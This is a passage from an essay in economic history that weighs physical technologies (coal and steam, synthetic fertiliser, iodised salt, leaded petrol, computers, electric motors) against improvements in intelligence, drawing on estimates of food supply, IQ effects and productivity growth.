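Ideas could sometimes replace coal, since a mine owner who needed to pump a fixed amount of water could burn less coal with a better engine. Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, Watt's burned 12.5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2. Tin miners in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, were among the first to use high-pressure engines, which saved fuel.

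For the country as a whole, better engines made coal more useful. Steam power grew about 276-fold between 1800 and 1907. Even if every engine in 1800 had been as wasteful as Newcomen's and every engine in 1907 as efficient as the best, running them all for an hour would have taken about 18 times as much coal in 1907 as in 1800. Each improvement made steam worth using for more purposes, and cheap coal gave engineers more reason to improve the engines. Ideas and energy were mainly complements. White's theory implies this, since he multiplied energy by the efficiency of the tools that used it.

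Coal mining also taught people engineering. Mine owners had to pump out water, avoid explosions and move heavy loads. George Stephenson and Richard Trevithick both began their careers in mining. As with cooking and the brain, a source of energy helped people develop some of the abilities they then used to exploit it.

The timing of the Industrial Revolution favours Mokyr, because people's ability to use coal had changed, while the coal had been there all along. The energy view better explains where cities grew in the nineteenth century and how industry became so large. In 1907, steam supplied more than 50 times as much power as water and other sources combined, which supplied slightly less than they had in 1830. Water power might have grown without steam, but it is hard to see how it could have grown that much.

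Better science would not necessarily have started the Industrial Revolution sooner. In the late eighteenth century, the best theorists of machines lived in France, and a French textbook of 1790 explained steam engines better than anything in English. But France had too few people who could build and maintain the engines. By the early nineteenth century, more than 10,000 English artisans were working there, many of them engineers and mechanics.

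## Synthetic fertiliser

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber could make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen on a laboratory bench, but no factory had equipment that could make it on a large scale. The French theorists of steam had faced much the same problem. Another German, Carl Bosch, led the four years of work that produced the equipment. Ammonia made by the Haber–Bosch process is now the raw material for most nitrogen fertiliser, and the usual estimate is that about half of humanity depends on it for food. Synthetic fertiliser has as strong a claim as any physical technology to matter more than most cognitive ones.

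### Why crops run short of nitrogen

Living things need nitrogen to make protein and DNA. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but the atoms are bound so strongly in pairs that plants cannot use them. Some bacteria, including those in the roots of beans, clover and other legumes, can split the pairs. Each harvest removes nitrogen from the field, and the farmer has to replace it.

Before factories made fertiliser, farmers added nitrogen to the soil by recycling manure, straw and human waste, growing legumes between other crops, or ploughing in clover. *Nitrogen and food production* (Smil, 2002) reports that these methods could supply at most 120 to 150 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. China averaged about 50 kilograms in the early twentieth century, and a hectare fed about 5.5 people on a mostly vegetarian diet. By 2002 Chinese farmers were applying nearly 200 kilograms of manufactured nitrogen,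 and a hectare fed more than ten people, who ate much more meat.

Farmers could also buy bird droppings from Peru or nitrate from the Chilean desert. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the nitrate would run out. Others thought he was exaggerating, and estimates of how long it would last ranged from two decades to more than a century.

### Pressure, heat and a catalyst

The reaction that Haber used is

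$$\mathrm{N_2+3H_2\rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}.$$

It also runs backwards, so a mixture of the three gases eventually settles at a balance where

$$K=\frac{p_{\mathrm{NH_3}}^2}{p_{\mathrm{N_2}}\,p_{\mathrm{H_2}}^3}.$$

Each $p$ is the pressure that one gas contributes, and $K$ depends on the temperature. If an engineer squeezes the mixture until every pressure doubles, the top of the fraction becomes 4 times as large and the bottom 16 times as large. More ammonia then forms until the fraction returns to $K$. When ammonia is only a small part of the gas, doubling the pressure roughly doubles its share. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Bosch attributes this to ammonia taking up half the volume of the gases that form it.

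At room temperature the reaction is far too slow to be useful. Heating speeds it up, but because the reaction gives off heat, a higher temperature also lowers $K$ and leaves less ammonia at equilibrium. A catalyst speeds up the reaction without changing $K$, so the chemist can work at a lower temperature and get more ammonia.

### From the bench to the factory

The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch* recounts that Henry Le Chatelier, who first suggested using high pressure, tried before Haber but gave up after a laboratory explosion. Haber and his colleague Robert Le Rossignol succeeded at about 175 atmospheres and 550 °C, with osmium and uranium as catalysts. The chemical company BASF bought the rights and asked Bosch to scale up the process for industrial production.

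Bosch said in his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), that he needed cheap gases, a practical catalyst and equipment that could survive the conditions. His team got hydrogen from coal, and it remained the largest cost. The catalyst was harder to find. BASF had bought the world's supply of osmium, which was only a few kilograms. Bosch's colleagues did about 20,000 tests in 24 small reactors that ran day and night for years, and found that iron mixed with other substances would work.

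The first two production tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch had trained as a metallurgist, and he had the steel examined under a microscope, which chemical engineers almost never did at the time. Hot hydrogen had entered the steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. The team tried protecting the steel with other metals, without success. Bosch then realised that he could use separate parts to keep the gas in and to withstand the pressure. He put a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong jacket and drilled holes in the jacket. Hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped through the holes before it could do any damage.

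Compressors caused trouble for years. The early ones ran for at most half a day without stopping, and every stoppage disrupted the whole plant for hours. BASF eventually built 3,000-horsepower machines that ran for six months. Bosch thought no single problem had ever occupied so many people.

The factory opened at Oppau in 1913 and, according to Slate (2013), captured about 7,300 tons of nitrogen in its first year. In *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Brioche (2026) estimates that the ammonia produced worldwide in 2025 contained about 160 million tonnes of nitrogen, nearly 22,000 times as much. The ammonia itself weighed about 195 million tonnes, and China made 31 per cent of it.

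Making a kilogram of nitrogen in ammonia takes at least 32 megajoules, according to *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008). At that rate, production in 2025 used at least 5.1 exajoules, a little under 1 per cent of the roughly 600 exajoules of primary energy the world uses each year. Most of this energy comes from natural gas and coal, which also supply the hydrogen. According to an estimate in a Rural 21 article, 1.78 billion people a year eat food that depends on imported fertiliser or on imported gas used to make fertiliser.

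### How many people it feeds

Smil estimated the number by tracing where the nitrogen in food comes from. In the mid-1990s, synthetic fertiliser supplied 44 to 51 per cent of the nitrogen that crops received. About 85 per cent of the protein people ate came from crops, directly or through animals that had eaten them. Multiplying the two shares gives 37 to 43 per cent, and Smil concluded that about 40 per cent of humanity owed its survival to the process.

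The multiplication assumes that a kilogram of factory-made nitrogen produces as much food as a kilogram from anywhere else. Smil reports that crops take up a smaller share of fertiliser nitrogen than of the nitrogen in organic matter, which would make 40 per cent slightly too high. But some of the nitrogen in manure and straw came from fertiliser in an earlier season, so the figure also leaves out some of fertiliser's contribution.

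As a check, Smil calculated how many people the farming methods of 1900 could have fed a century later. In 1900, farmers used very little bought-in nitrogen and supported 1.625 billion people on 850 million hectares. The same yields on the 1.5 billion hectares farmed around 2000 would have fed 2.9 billion, or 3.2 billion with fish and grazing animals. On the richer average diet of 2000, the total falls to 2.4 billion, which was 40 per cent of the world's population. By this calculation, the other 60 per cent depended on fertiliser. That share is higher than the estimate being checked partly because the calculation also removes every other improvement in farming since 1900, such as better seeds and irrigation.

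To allow for those improvements, Erisman et al. assumed that without extra nitrogen, other advances would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. On that assumption, fertiliser fed 44 per cent of the world in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. If the other advances had instead raised productivity by 50 per cent, and the number of people fed had risen in proportion, the share in 2000 would have been 30 per cent. Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat, described the new varieties as the catalysts of the Green Revolution and fertiliser as its fuel. Each raised yields more when used with the other, so it is hard to say which figure is right.

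The figure people quote today, that synthetic fertiliser feeds about half the world's population, comes from an older estimate. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) takes the 48 per cent from Erisman et al. and holds it constant after 2008. That agrees with a separate estimate by Rosa and Gabrielli that fertiliser fed 3.8 billion people in 2019.

All these estimates take people's diets roughly as they are. Smil calculated that rich countries used about 35 per cent of the world's nitrogen fertiliser and could cut their use by half or more without going short of food, because much of it was used to produce meat and exports. He thought fertiliser made the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet for at least a third of humanity.

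Farmers could also use other sources of nitrogen. *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity* (Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, 2023) modelled how many people the world's existing farmland could support with and without synthetic fertiliser. With it, the maximum was between 8 and 20 billion, depending mainly on how much meat and dairy people ate. Without it, and with crops taking up 44 per cent of the nitrogen they received, as they do now, the maximum was 7.4 billion, somewhat fewer than are alive today. Even that would require more legumes, more recycling of waste and no crops grown for animals. If crops also took up 70 per cent of the nitrogen and farmers wasted much less manure, the maximum would rise to 13.9 billion. The model assumes that trade would get food to everyone who needed it.

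About half of humanity would be in danger if synthetic fertiliser disappeared tomorrow, but far fewer people might be if farmers had decades to prepare, because better farming methods can replace some of the ammonia. "Feeds half the world" is therefore a poor estimate of fertiliser's social saving, which is meant to measure what it adds over the next best alternative.

Feeding four billion people is also different from saving four billion lives, because many of them would never have been born without the process. People disagree about whether allowing more people to be born is as good as preventing deaths. The process has also done serious harm. Germany used it to make explosives in the First World War, after a blockade cut off Chilean nitrate. Erisman et al. link it to 100–150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars, but that seems too many to blame on one process, since armies already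 had other weapons and other sources of nitrate. They also calculate that farmers used about 100 million tonnes of manufactured nitrogen in 2005, of which only 17 million reached people as food. Much of the rest polluted air and water.

Even if the true share were only a quarter of humanity, that would be about two billion people. Nobody has a comparable estimate for writing, money or printing, but their effects are much harder to count.

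### Dividing the credit

A defender of the origin claim can argue that the process came from chemists' intelligence. Bosch's work supports this, because his team twice solved the problem of a scarce or missing material. They replaced scarce osmium with iron, and they made up for the lack of hydrogen-resistant steel with an ingenious design.

A critic can answer that intelligence cannot explain why the process came in 1913, because people were just as intelligent in 1800, when chemists already knew that ammonia consists of nitrogen and hydrogen. By 1913 they also had a theory of chemical equilibrium, strong steel tubes, compressors from the new business of liquefying air, plenty of coal, and a company rich enough to pay hundreds of scientists. Le Chatelier had already thought of using high pressure, so somebody else might well have succeeded before long if Haber had not.

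The defender may reply that the theory, the tubes and the compressors were products of intelligence too. That is true, but the same can be said of every invention. Suppose the value of invention $i$ is $V_i=I\,r_i$, where $I$ is human intelligence and $r_i$ covers everything particular to that invention. Comparing two inventions then gives

$$\frac{V_i}{V_j}=\frac{I\,r_i}{I\,r_j}=\frac{r_i}{r_j}.$$

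Intelligence is a cause of all inventions, so we can't use it to judge which of them matters most. If $r$ is 100 for fertiliser and 1 for the paper clip, fertiliser is worth 100 times as much, however much of the credit for both belongs to intelligence.

The defender's better reply is that a common cause is especially worth increasing. In the formula, making fertiliser 10 per cent better raises the value of one invention, while a 10 per cent increase in $I$ raises the value of them all. This leverage claim does not depend on how we rank past inventions, but it assumes that extra intelligence would add as much as the formula implies, which takes us back to the difference between total and marginal value. Extra intelligence would surely have helped BASF with some things. Bosch said that chemists could not explain how the mixed catalysts worked until many years later, and a better theory might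 have saved thousands of tests. But extra intelligence would have done less to shorten the long trials that showed whether a catalyst would last.

Inventions depend on food as well as intelligence, so the argument that intelligence matters more because other inventions depend on it also applies to food. If 48 per cent of humanity depends on synthetic fertiliser, then fertiliser has made the population, and so the number of human minds, about 1.9 times as large as it could otherwise be. Anyone who values intelligence as the source of inventions should count that in fertiliser's favour. Someone who thinks technologies that affect thinking matter more can still object that billions more people are no substitute for a mind that can do what no person can.

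### The budget of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is another scientific achievement that was mostly industrial work. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending of $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for $74 million, or 3.9 per cent. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, accounted for 63 per cent, and Hanford, which made plutonium, for 21 per cent. Adding Oak Ridge's own laboratory and the budget's separate line for research to Los Alamos brings research spending to 9 per cent of the total.

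In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that German physicists were not too far behind in understanding the bomb, but that Germany never came close to an industrial programme. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, telling Congress that the bomb required scientists but that scientists alone could not have made it.

Los Alamos was therefore far more important than 3.9 per cent suggests. The United States needed both a working design from Los Alamos and uranium and plutonium from the plants to build a bomb, so either could be given all the credit. The budget also leaves out the earlier research that the physicists relied on, including the discovery of nuclear fission in Germany in 1938, and it counts the engineers who designed the plants as part of the cost of production. The shares do measure how much a small percentage saving would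 have reduced the total cost. Making Los Alamos 10 per cent cheaper would have cut the total by 0.4 per cent, while the same percentage saving at Oak Ridge and Hanford would have cut it by 8.4 per cent.

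## Iodised salt and leaded petrol

Fertiliser increased the number of people without improving how well they think. Iodised salt did improve thinking across whole countries, and leaded petrol impaired it. American companies began selling both in the 1920s, and economists and health researchers have since estimated how each affected people's intelligence. These estimates are the closest thing to a direct test of the leverage claim.

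### What iodine and lead do to the brain

The thyroid, a gland in the neck, uses iodine to make hormones that guide the growth of a fetus's nerve cells. In early pregnancy the fetus depends on its mother's hormones, and a child cannot fully recover from a shortage at that stage. Adults need about 150 micrograms of iodine a day, or roughly four grams in a lifetime. Seafood contains plenty, but many inland soils contain little. A shortage can make the thyroid swell into a goitre. A severe shortage in pregnancy can leave the child with a profound intellectual disability, while a milder one reduces the child's mental ability without anyone noticing.

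Lead has no use in the body, and it resembles calcium closely enough to interfere with signals between nerve cells. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, a review of pollution from light aircraft, explains that children absorb four to five times as much lead from their surroundings as adults do, and that the barrier between their blood and brain is undeveloped. It cites an estimate that IQ falls by 7.4 points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre), but by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. Each extra microgram per decilitre therefore lowers IQ about six times as much in the lower range as in the higher one.

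Lanphear and colleagues combined data from several countries in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005) and found no safe threshold. Even children whose blood lead had never reached 7.5 micrograms per decilitre showed some loss of intellectual function. Before 1970, American doctors had worried only about levels above 60.

### Iodine and the Army Air Forces

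Iodised salt went on sale across the United States in 1924. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used military records to estimate its effect. Doctors who examined recruits in the First World War had recorded goitres, which showed where iodine was scarce before salt was iodised. Records from the Second World War showed where and when recruits were born, and whether the Army had sent them to its ground forces or to its Air Forces, which tended to get men with higher test scores.

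Feyrer and colleagues compared men born before and after salt was iodised, in areas where goitre was common and areas where it was rare. Suppose the share of recruits entering the Air Forces rose from 20 to 30 per cent in a high-goitre area and from 20 to 25 per cent in a low-goitre one. They would treat the 5-point rise in the low-goitre area as the effect of national changes, such as the Air Forces' need for more men, and attribute the extra 5 points in the high-goitre area to salt. Because they compared changes over time, any permanent difference between the two areas would not affect the result.

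Iodised salt raised IQ by an estimated 15 points or so in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the US population. If nobody else gained, the national average rose by just under 4 points, about as much as average scores were rising each decade from all causes combined.

The finding that iodine helped is more secure than the figure of 15 points. Feyrer and colleagues inferred ability from where the Army sent each man, which depended on much besides test scores, so they had to decide how large a rise in ability a given change in assignment implied. The method also fails if high-goitre areas were catching up for another reason, such as better schools or a different experience of the Depression. Trials in which researchers give iodine to families avoid this problem but usually cover a shorter period. The charity Giving What We Can has discussed whether estimates based on such trials understate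 the benefits, given the large effects found in the United States and Switzerland.

Iodised salt also did some harm. Thyroid-related deaths rose sharply after its introduction, mainly among older people, especially women. A thyroid that has adapted to a lifelong shortage can produce dangerous amounts of hormone when iodine suddenly becomes plentiful.

### Iodine and income

Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2020), in *When It Rains It Pours*, followed the effects into adult life by comparing people who were in the womb after the change with slightly older people, in states with high and low natural iodine deficiency. Iodised salt raised income by 11 per cent, the share of people in the labour force by 0.68 percentage points, and the share in full-time work by 0.9 points. Most of the gain came from young women. In Switzerland, by contrast, it was mainly men who moved from manual work into jobs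 that required more thinking.

The income figure provides a rough check on the IQ figure. In a 2002 estimate of the benefits of reducing lead exposure, Scott Grosse and colleagues assumed that one IQ point raises a worker's productivity by 1.76 to 2.38 per cent. At that rate, an 11 per cent rise in income corresponds to about 5 or 6 points, and a 15-point gain would raise income by roughly 26 to 36 per cent. Both iodine studies could be right, because a state with high average deficiency also contained many people who had enough iodine. But the comparison is another reason to treat 15 points as a high estimate.

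Neither study measures how much richer the whole country became, because people from iodine-poor states may have taken good jobs from people elsewhere, just as cities with presses or coal may have grown at the expense of other cities.

### What leaded petrol took away

Leaded petrol was a physical technology. Engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which allowed them to build more powerful engines. Ethanol also prevented knocking, so drivers could have had much of the benefit without the lead.

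McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much intelligence Americans lost to lead. They used blood tests from 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, before these surveys, they predicted blood lead from leaded petrol sales, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then used Lanphear and colleagues' findings to estimate the loss at each level of exposure.

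The total loss for Americans alive in 2015 was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points on average, and essentially all of them had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children. Only 1.4 per cent of children born between 2011 and 2015 had levels that high.

Some of this loss came from paint and pipes, although McFarland and colleagues describe petrol as the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The predictions for earlier years are reliable only if blood lead followed petrol sales as closely then as it did later. Evidence from Shanghai makes this plausible. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that 57.8 per cent of the city's children had more than 10 micrograms in 1997, when it began to phase out leaded petrol, and 25.7 per cent did a year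 later. The link between lead and IQ is less certain, because families in polluted neighbourhoods also tend to be poorer, and statistical adjustments may not remove all the effects of poverty. But a single blood test misses lead that has built up in the bones, so the true loss could be larger.

Lead is still common in poorer countries. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 800 million children have unsafe levels of it in their blood (Shetty, 2026, *Over 800 Million Children Have Unsafe Lead Levels In Their Blood*). *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimates that lead exposure cost $6 trillion in 2019, or 6.9 per cent of the world's output. MDedge, a medical news site, gives the study's range as $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion.

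Only 23 per cent of that cost, about $1.4 trillion or 1.6 per cent of world output, comes from lost intelligence, which is the part relevant to the leverage claim. The rest is the value that Larsen and Sánchez-Triana placed on 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes. A researcher on a rival project, whose preliminary estimate was 1.57 million, questioned that number of deaths, according to the American public radio station WYSO (2023). WHO's *Countries move to accelerate action against lead poisoning* (2026) gives more than 3.5 million.

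Dividing that by the 765 million IQ points that young children lost in 2019 gives about $1,800 a point. Grosse and colleagues' figures for the United States imply $13,000 to $17,000 a point, in 2000 prices. Both studies assume that each point raises earnings by a certain percentage, so the gap mostly reflects the difference in wages. If that assumption is right, the same gain in IQ is worth far more in a country that already has good schools, machines and employers, as one would expect if intelligence and everything else are complements.

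### Bostrom's 1 per cent

Earnings may be the wrong measure of a better mind, because a scientist's ideas can benefit people who never pay for them. The philosopher Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, imagined a cheap, safe drug that improved all-round cognitive performance by 1 per cent. Nobody would notice much difference in any one person. But if all the world's scientists took it, and there were 10 million of them, the effect on scientific progress would be

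$$10{,}000{,}000\times 0.01=100{,}000$$

extra scientists. Bostrom concluded that the inventor would contribute more each year than even Einstein or Darwin could at their peak. Relativity, he pointed out, is little use to a geneticist, but every scientist uses a brain.

The calculation is more robust than it looks. Suppose scientific progress depends on the number of scientists, $N$, multiplied by their average ability, $q$:

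$$\text{progress}=(qN)^{\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is less than one, scientists get in one another's way or run out of easy problems. At $\lambda=0.5$, the drug and 100,000 extra scientists would each speed up progress by only about 0.5 per cent. Bostrom's comparison therefore still holds, but the extra scientists add less to progress than they would if $\lambda$ were one.

The comparison is less favourable to the drug once equipment is counted. New scientists usually come with laboratories and budgets, whereas the drug would add neither. If brains and equipment contribute equally to progress ($a=0.5$ in the first section's toy formula), the drug is equivalent to adding about 50,000 fully equipped scientists. That is still a large gain from one invention, and it would require no extra salaries.

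An argument in the other direction concerns people of exceptional intelligence. *3 Ways to Advance Science* (80,000 Hours, 2012), a later version of Bostrom's text, says there is good reason to think the effect would be much greater than that of 100,000 scientists. One possible reason is that a small rise in the average IQ greatly increases the number of very high scorers. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score above 130. If everyone gained one point, that share would rise by 17 per cent, to about 2.7 per cent. If breakthroughs come mostly from such people, a small general improvement could have a very large effect.

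Leaded petrol allows a rough test of the idea that scientific progress depends mainly on how many people exceed some fixed score. If every American born between 1966 and 1970 lost 5.9 IQ points, the share scoring above 130 on an unchanged scale would have fallen from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent, a loss of almost two-thirds. Yet American science and software did very well in the 1990s and 2000s, when that generation was entering its prime. They might have done better still without lead, and the country also attracted many scientists from abroad. Test publishers also reset the average to 100 from time to time, which hides such losses. Still, so large a loss left no obvious trace, which makes the idea hard to believe.

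The iodine results are a poor guide to what Bostrom's drug would do, since the largest gains went to people with a deficiency, few of whom were likely to become scientists. There is also no obvious way to convert IQ points into his 1 per cent improvement. IQ shows how a person compares with others, so someone with a score of 101 is not 1 per cent better at thinking than someone with a score of 100. On Grosse and colleagues' assumption about productivity, a 1 per cent gain would take only half an IQ point. By that standard, iodised salt gave the average American several times Bostrom's 1 per cent.

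### Salt and clean water

Iodising salt costs about five cents per person per year, so supplying the roughly 120 million Americans of the late 1920s would cost $6 million a year in today's money. About 2.6 million babies were born each year, and an average gain of just under 4 IQ points per baby would total nearly 10 million points, at about 60 cents each. Even if the true gain was only a quarter as large, a point would cost about $2.50, compared with the $1,800 or more that it adds to earnings.

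Clean water is a good physical health measure to compare with iodised salt, because American cities began filtering and chlorinating their water at about the same time. The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in death rates in large cities in the early twentieth century. They put the benefits at 23 times the cost, which was about $500 for each year of life saved. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later re-examined the evidence and found that clean water had done little to reduce total deaths, although filtration had cut infant deaths by 11 to 12 per cent.

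Iodised salt therefore produced far more benefit per dollar than clean water, even on Cutler and Miller's figures. But so little was spent on iodising salt that its total benefit could still be smaller. If their estimate is correct, clean water prevented an enormous number of deaths, and many people would give up 4 IQ points to avoid losing a child.

Lab Online's *Lead exposure causes far more death, IQ loss than we thought* (2023) reports that lead now does three times as much damage to health worldwide as unsafe water, poor sanitation and unwashed hands combined. Most of the estimated damage is from heart disease, and many countries have already dealt with the worst of their water problems, so the comparison does not show that intelligence matters three times as much as clean water.

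Iodised salt did so much good for so little money because some brains lacked four grams of a cheap element. Once people have enough iodine, more of it does not raise their intelligence and can harm the thyroid. The success of iodised salt is therefore not evidence that the next way of improving minds will be as cheap.

### Repairing minds and improving them

Neither iodised salt nor the removal of lead transformed society. If iodine raised IQ by just under 4 points on average, Grosse and colleagues' assumption implies that it eventually made American workers 7 to 9 per cent more productive. The gain arrived slowly, as people born after 1924 replaced older workers. Over 45 years it would have added 0.14 to 0.19 percentage points a year to growth, about a quarter of what Crafts reports for computers and communications equipment before 1990. That is a large effect for a change to table salt,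 but few people would have noticed it at the time.

A defender of the leverage claim can reply that these measures only restored normal ability, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about minds that go beyond the human range, which nobody can test by curing a deficiency. The reply is stronger for lead, because the harm was new. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates that people before industry had 0.016 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, less than a three-hundredth of the level in nearly every American child in the late 1970s. The reply is weaker for iodine, because people in some inland regions had been short of it for as long as anyone had lived there, so iodised salt raised ability in those regions above any earlier level.

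The results count against Yudkowsky's claim in his 2007 talk that even a little improvement in human minds would start an accelerating process. Minds in the United States improved a little, then lead partly reversed the gain, and growth neither surged nor collapsed. Any further improvement took decades because each generation had to grow up first.

Attempts to raise healthy people above their normal ability have achieved much less than iodised salt did. Bostrom wrote in *Smart Policy*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that drugs and similar methods typically improved performance on some test tasks by 10 to 20 per cent. Memory techniques could produce gains of more than 1,000 per cent, but only on narrow tasks such as memorising lists. Neither produces the all-round improvement that his calculation requires.

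Embryo selection is now on sale. Since 2025 American companies such as Herasight and Nucleus Genomics have offered parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) a genetic prediction of each embryo's intelligence. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos is approximately

$$1.54\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}\times r.$$

The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for siblings being more alike than strangers. The correlation between the genetic score and actual IQ is $r$. If the score explains 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, $r$ is 0.22 and the gain is a little under 4 points. If it explains 15 per cent, the gain is about 6 points. Couples with fewer healthy embryos would gain less, and genetic scores are often worse at predicting differences between siblings than between strangers.

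About one American baby in forty is born through IVF. If each of those babies gained 6 IQ points, the average for a year's births would rise by 0.15 points, and the children would not start work for another two decades.

Brain implants are further from improving healthy minds. Neuralink and its competitors have tested devices that let paralysed people move a cursor or communicate by thought. These can change a patient's life, but like iodised salt they restore an ability most people already have. A healthy person can move a cursor by hand, and moving it by thought would not make them better at deciding where to click.

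## Computers before modern AI

Electronic computers provide a quicker test of the leverage claim than iodised salt does, because an office can use a better calculating machine the day it arrives, whereas better brains arrive one generation at a time. Within a lifetime, computers made one kind of thinking, calculation, almost free, and economists have measured how much this added to growth.

### The price of a calculation

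*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares more than 200 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computer. Nordhaus measured computing power relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after adjusting for inflation. Because wages rose over the same period, the price fell by a factor of 73 trillion relative to the cost of an hour's work.

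Almost all of this happened after about 1945. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk took nine minutes to add a list of figures by hand and a minute and a half with one of its machines. As late as 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. After electronic computers arrived, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year and a half for six decades. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that costs were still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

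The figures for the oldest machines are rough, but the total seems sound. To check it, a colleague of Nordhaus had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion for the same machine. No other product on record has improved so much. Electricity became about 20 times cheaper relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction, while computing, at its average post-war rate, became about 16 billion times cheaper over the same span.

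Engineers also used computers to design better computers, a small version of the loop in the feedback claim. Progress was extraordinarily fast, but it didn't accelerate steadily, as it should have if each improvement had made the next one easier. The price of computing fell more slowly in the decade after 1975 than in the three decades before it, then faster than ever between 1985 and 1995. Progress may have been uneven because people still had to do the hardest parts of the design.

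### Solow's remark

In the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies were spending billions of dollars on information technology, but analysts could not show that it added much to productivity (Oliner and Sichel, *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, 1994). Output per hour of work in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2 per cent between 1979 and 1997 (*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, Issues in Science and Technology).

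One explanation is that computers were everywhere but still made up a small part of the economy. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, puts it first in a list of possible answers. The economic historian David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites a calculation by Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993. Computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of national income and software 0.7 per cent, and the amounts in use grew by 17 and 15 per cent a year. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives

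$$0.009\times 17+0.007\times 15\approx 0.26$$

percentage points of growth a year. The contribution was smaller still in the early days. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 per cent of the country's capital in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000.

Computers' contribution to growth later rose but remained modest. Solow later said that computers had appeared in the statistics, according to a reader's comment on Yoram's *Solow's computer age quote*. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite estimates that information and communications technology added at most one percentage point a year to growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. An extra point a year for 20 years makes an economy about 22 per cent larger than it would otherwise be, while computing became more than 300,000 times cheaper over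 the same length of time at the pace Nordhaus found after 1980.

Official figures probably miss some of the benefit. David gives the example of airlines that used computers to take bookings at any hour, which helped customers without raising measured output. The size of such gains is hard to estimate. Basing the social saving on what today's calculations would cost by hand would give an absurdly large figure, because it would include work that nobody would pay people to do. By 2005 the United States had about a trillion of Nordhaus's units of computing power for every hour that people worked. Matching that by hand would take about a trillion clerks per worker, and much of the rise in computing power has gone to tasks such as drawing the pictures on a screen.

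Companies keep buying computing power until the last calculation is worth no more than it costs. When the cost falls a trillionfold, they add uses that are each worth almost nothing. Like water, calculation may have enormous total value even though one more unit of it is worth very little.

### Electric motors and factory floors

David's *Computer and Dynamo* offered a more hopeful answer to Solow. It compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electricity, and argued that factories had also taken decades to benefit from electric power. Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but at the end of that decade electric motors supplied less than half a per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5 per cent in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*,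 put it at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, factory owners kept the shafts and used electric motors to turn sections of them, because replacing a working building was not worth the money. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed walls strong enough to hold heavy shafts, so owners could build light, single-storey ones. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the extra output from the same workers and equipment mattered more than the energy saved.

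For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 that rate rose to more than 5 per cent, with gains in almost every industry. Electricity was not the only cause. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. These changes gave employers a strong reason to reorganise their factories just as electricity made it easier.

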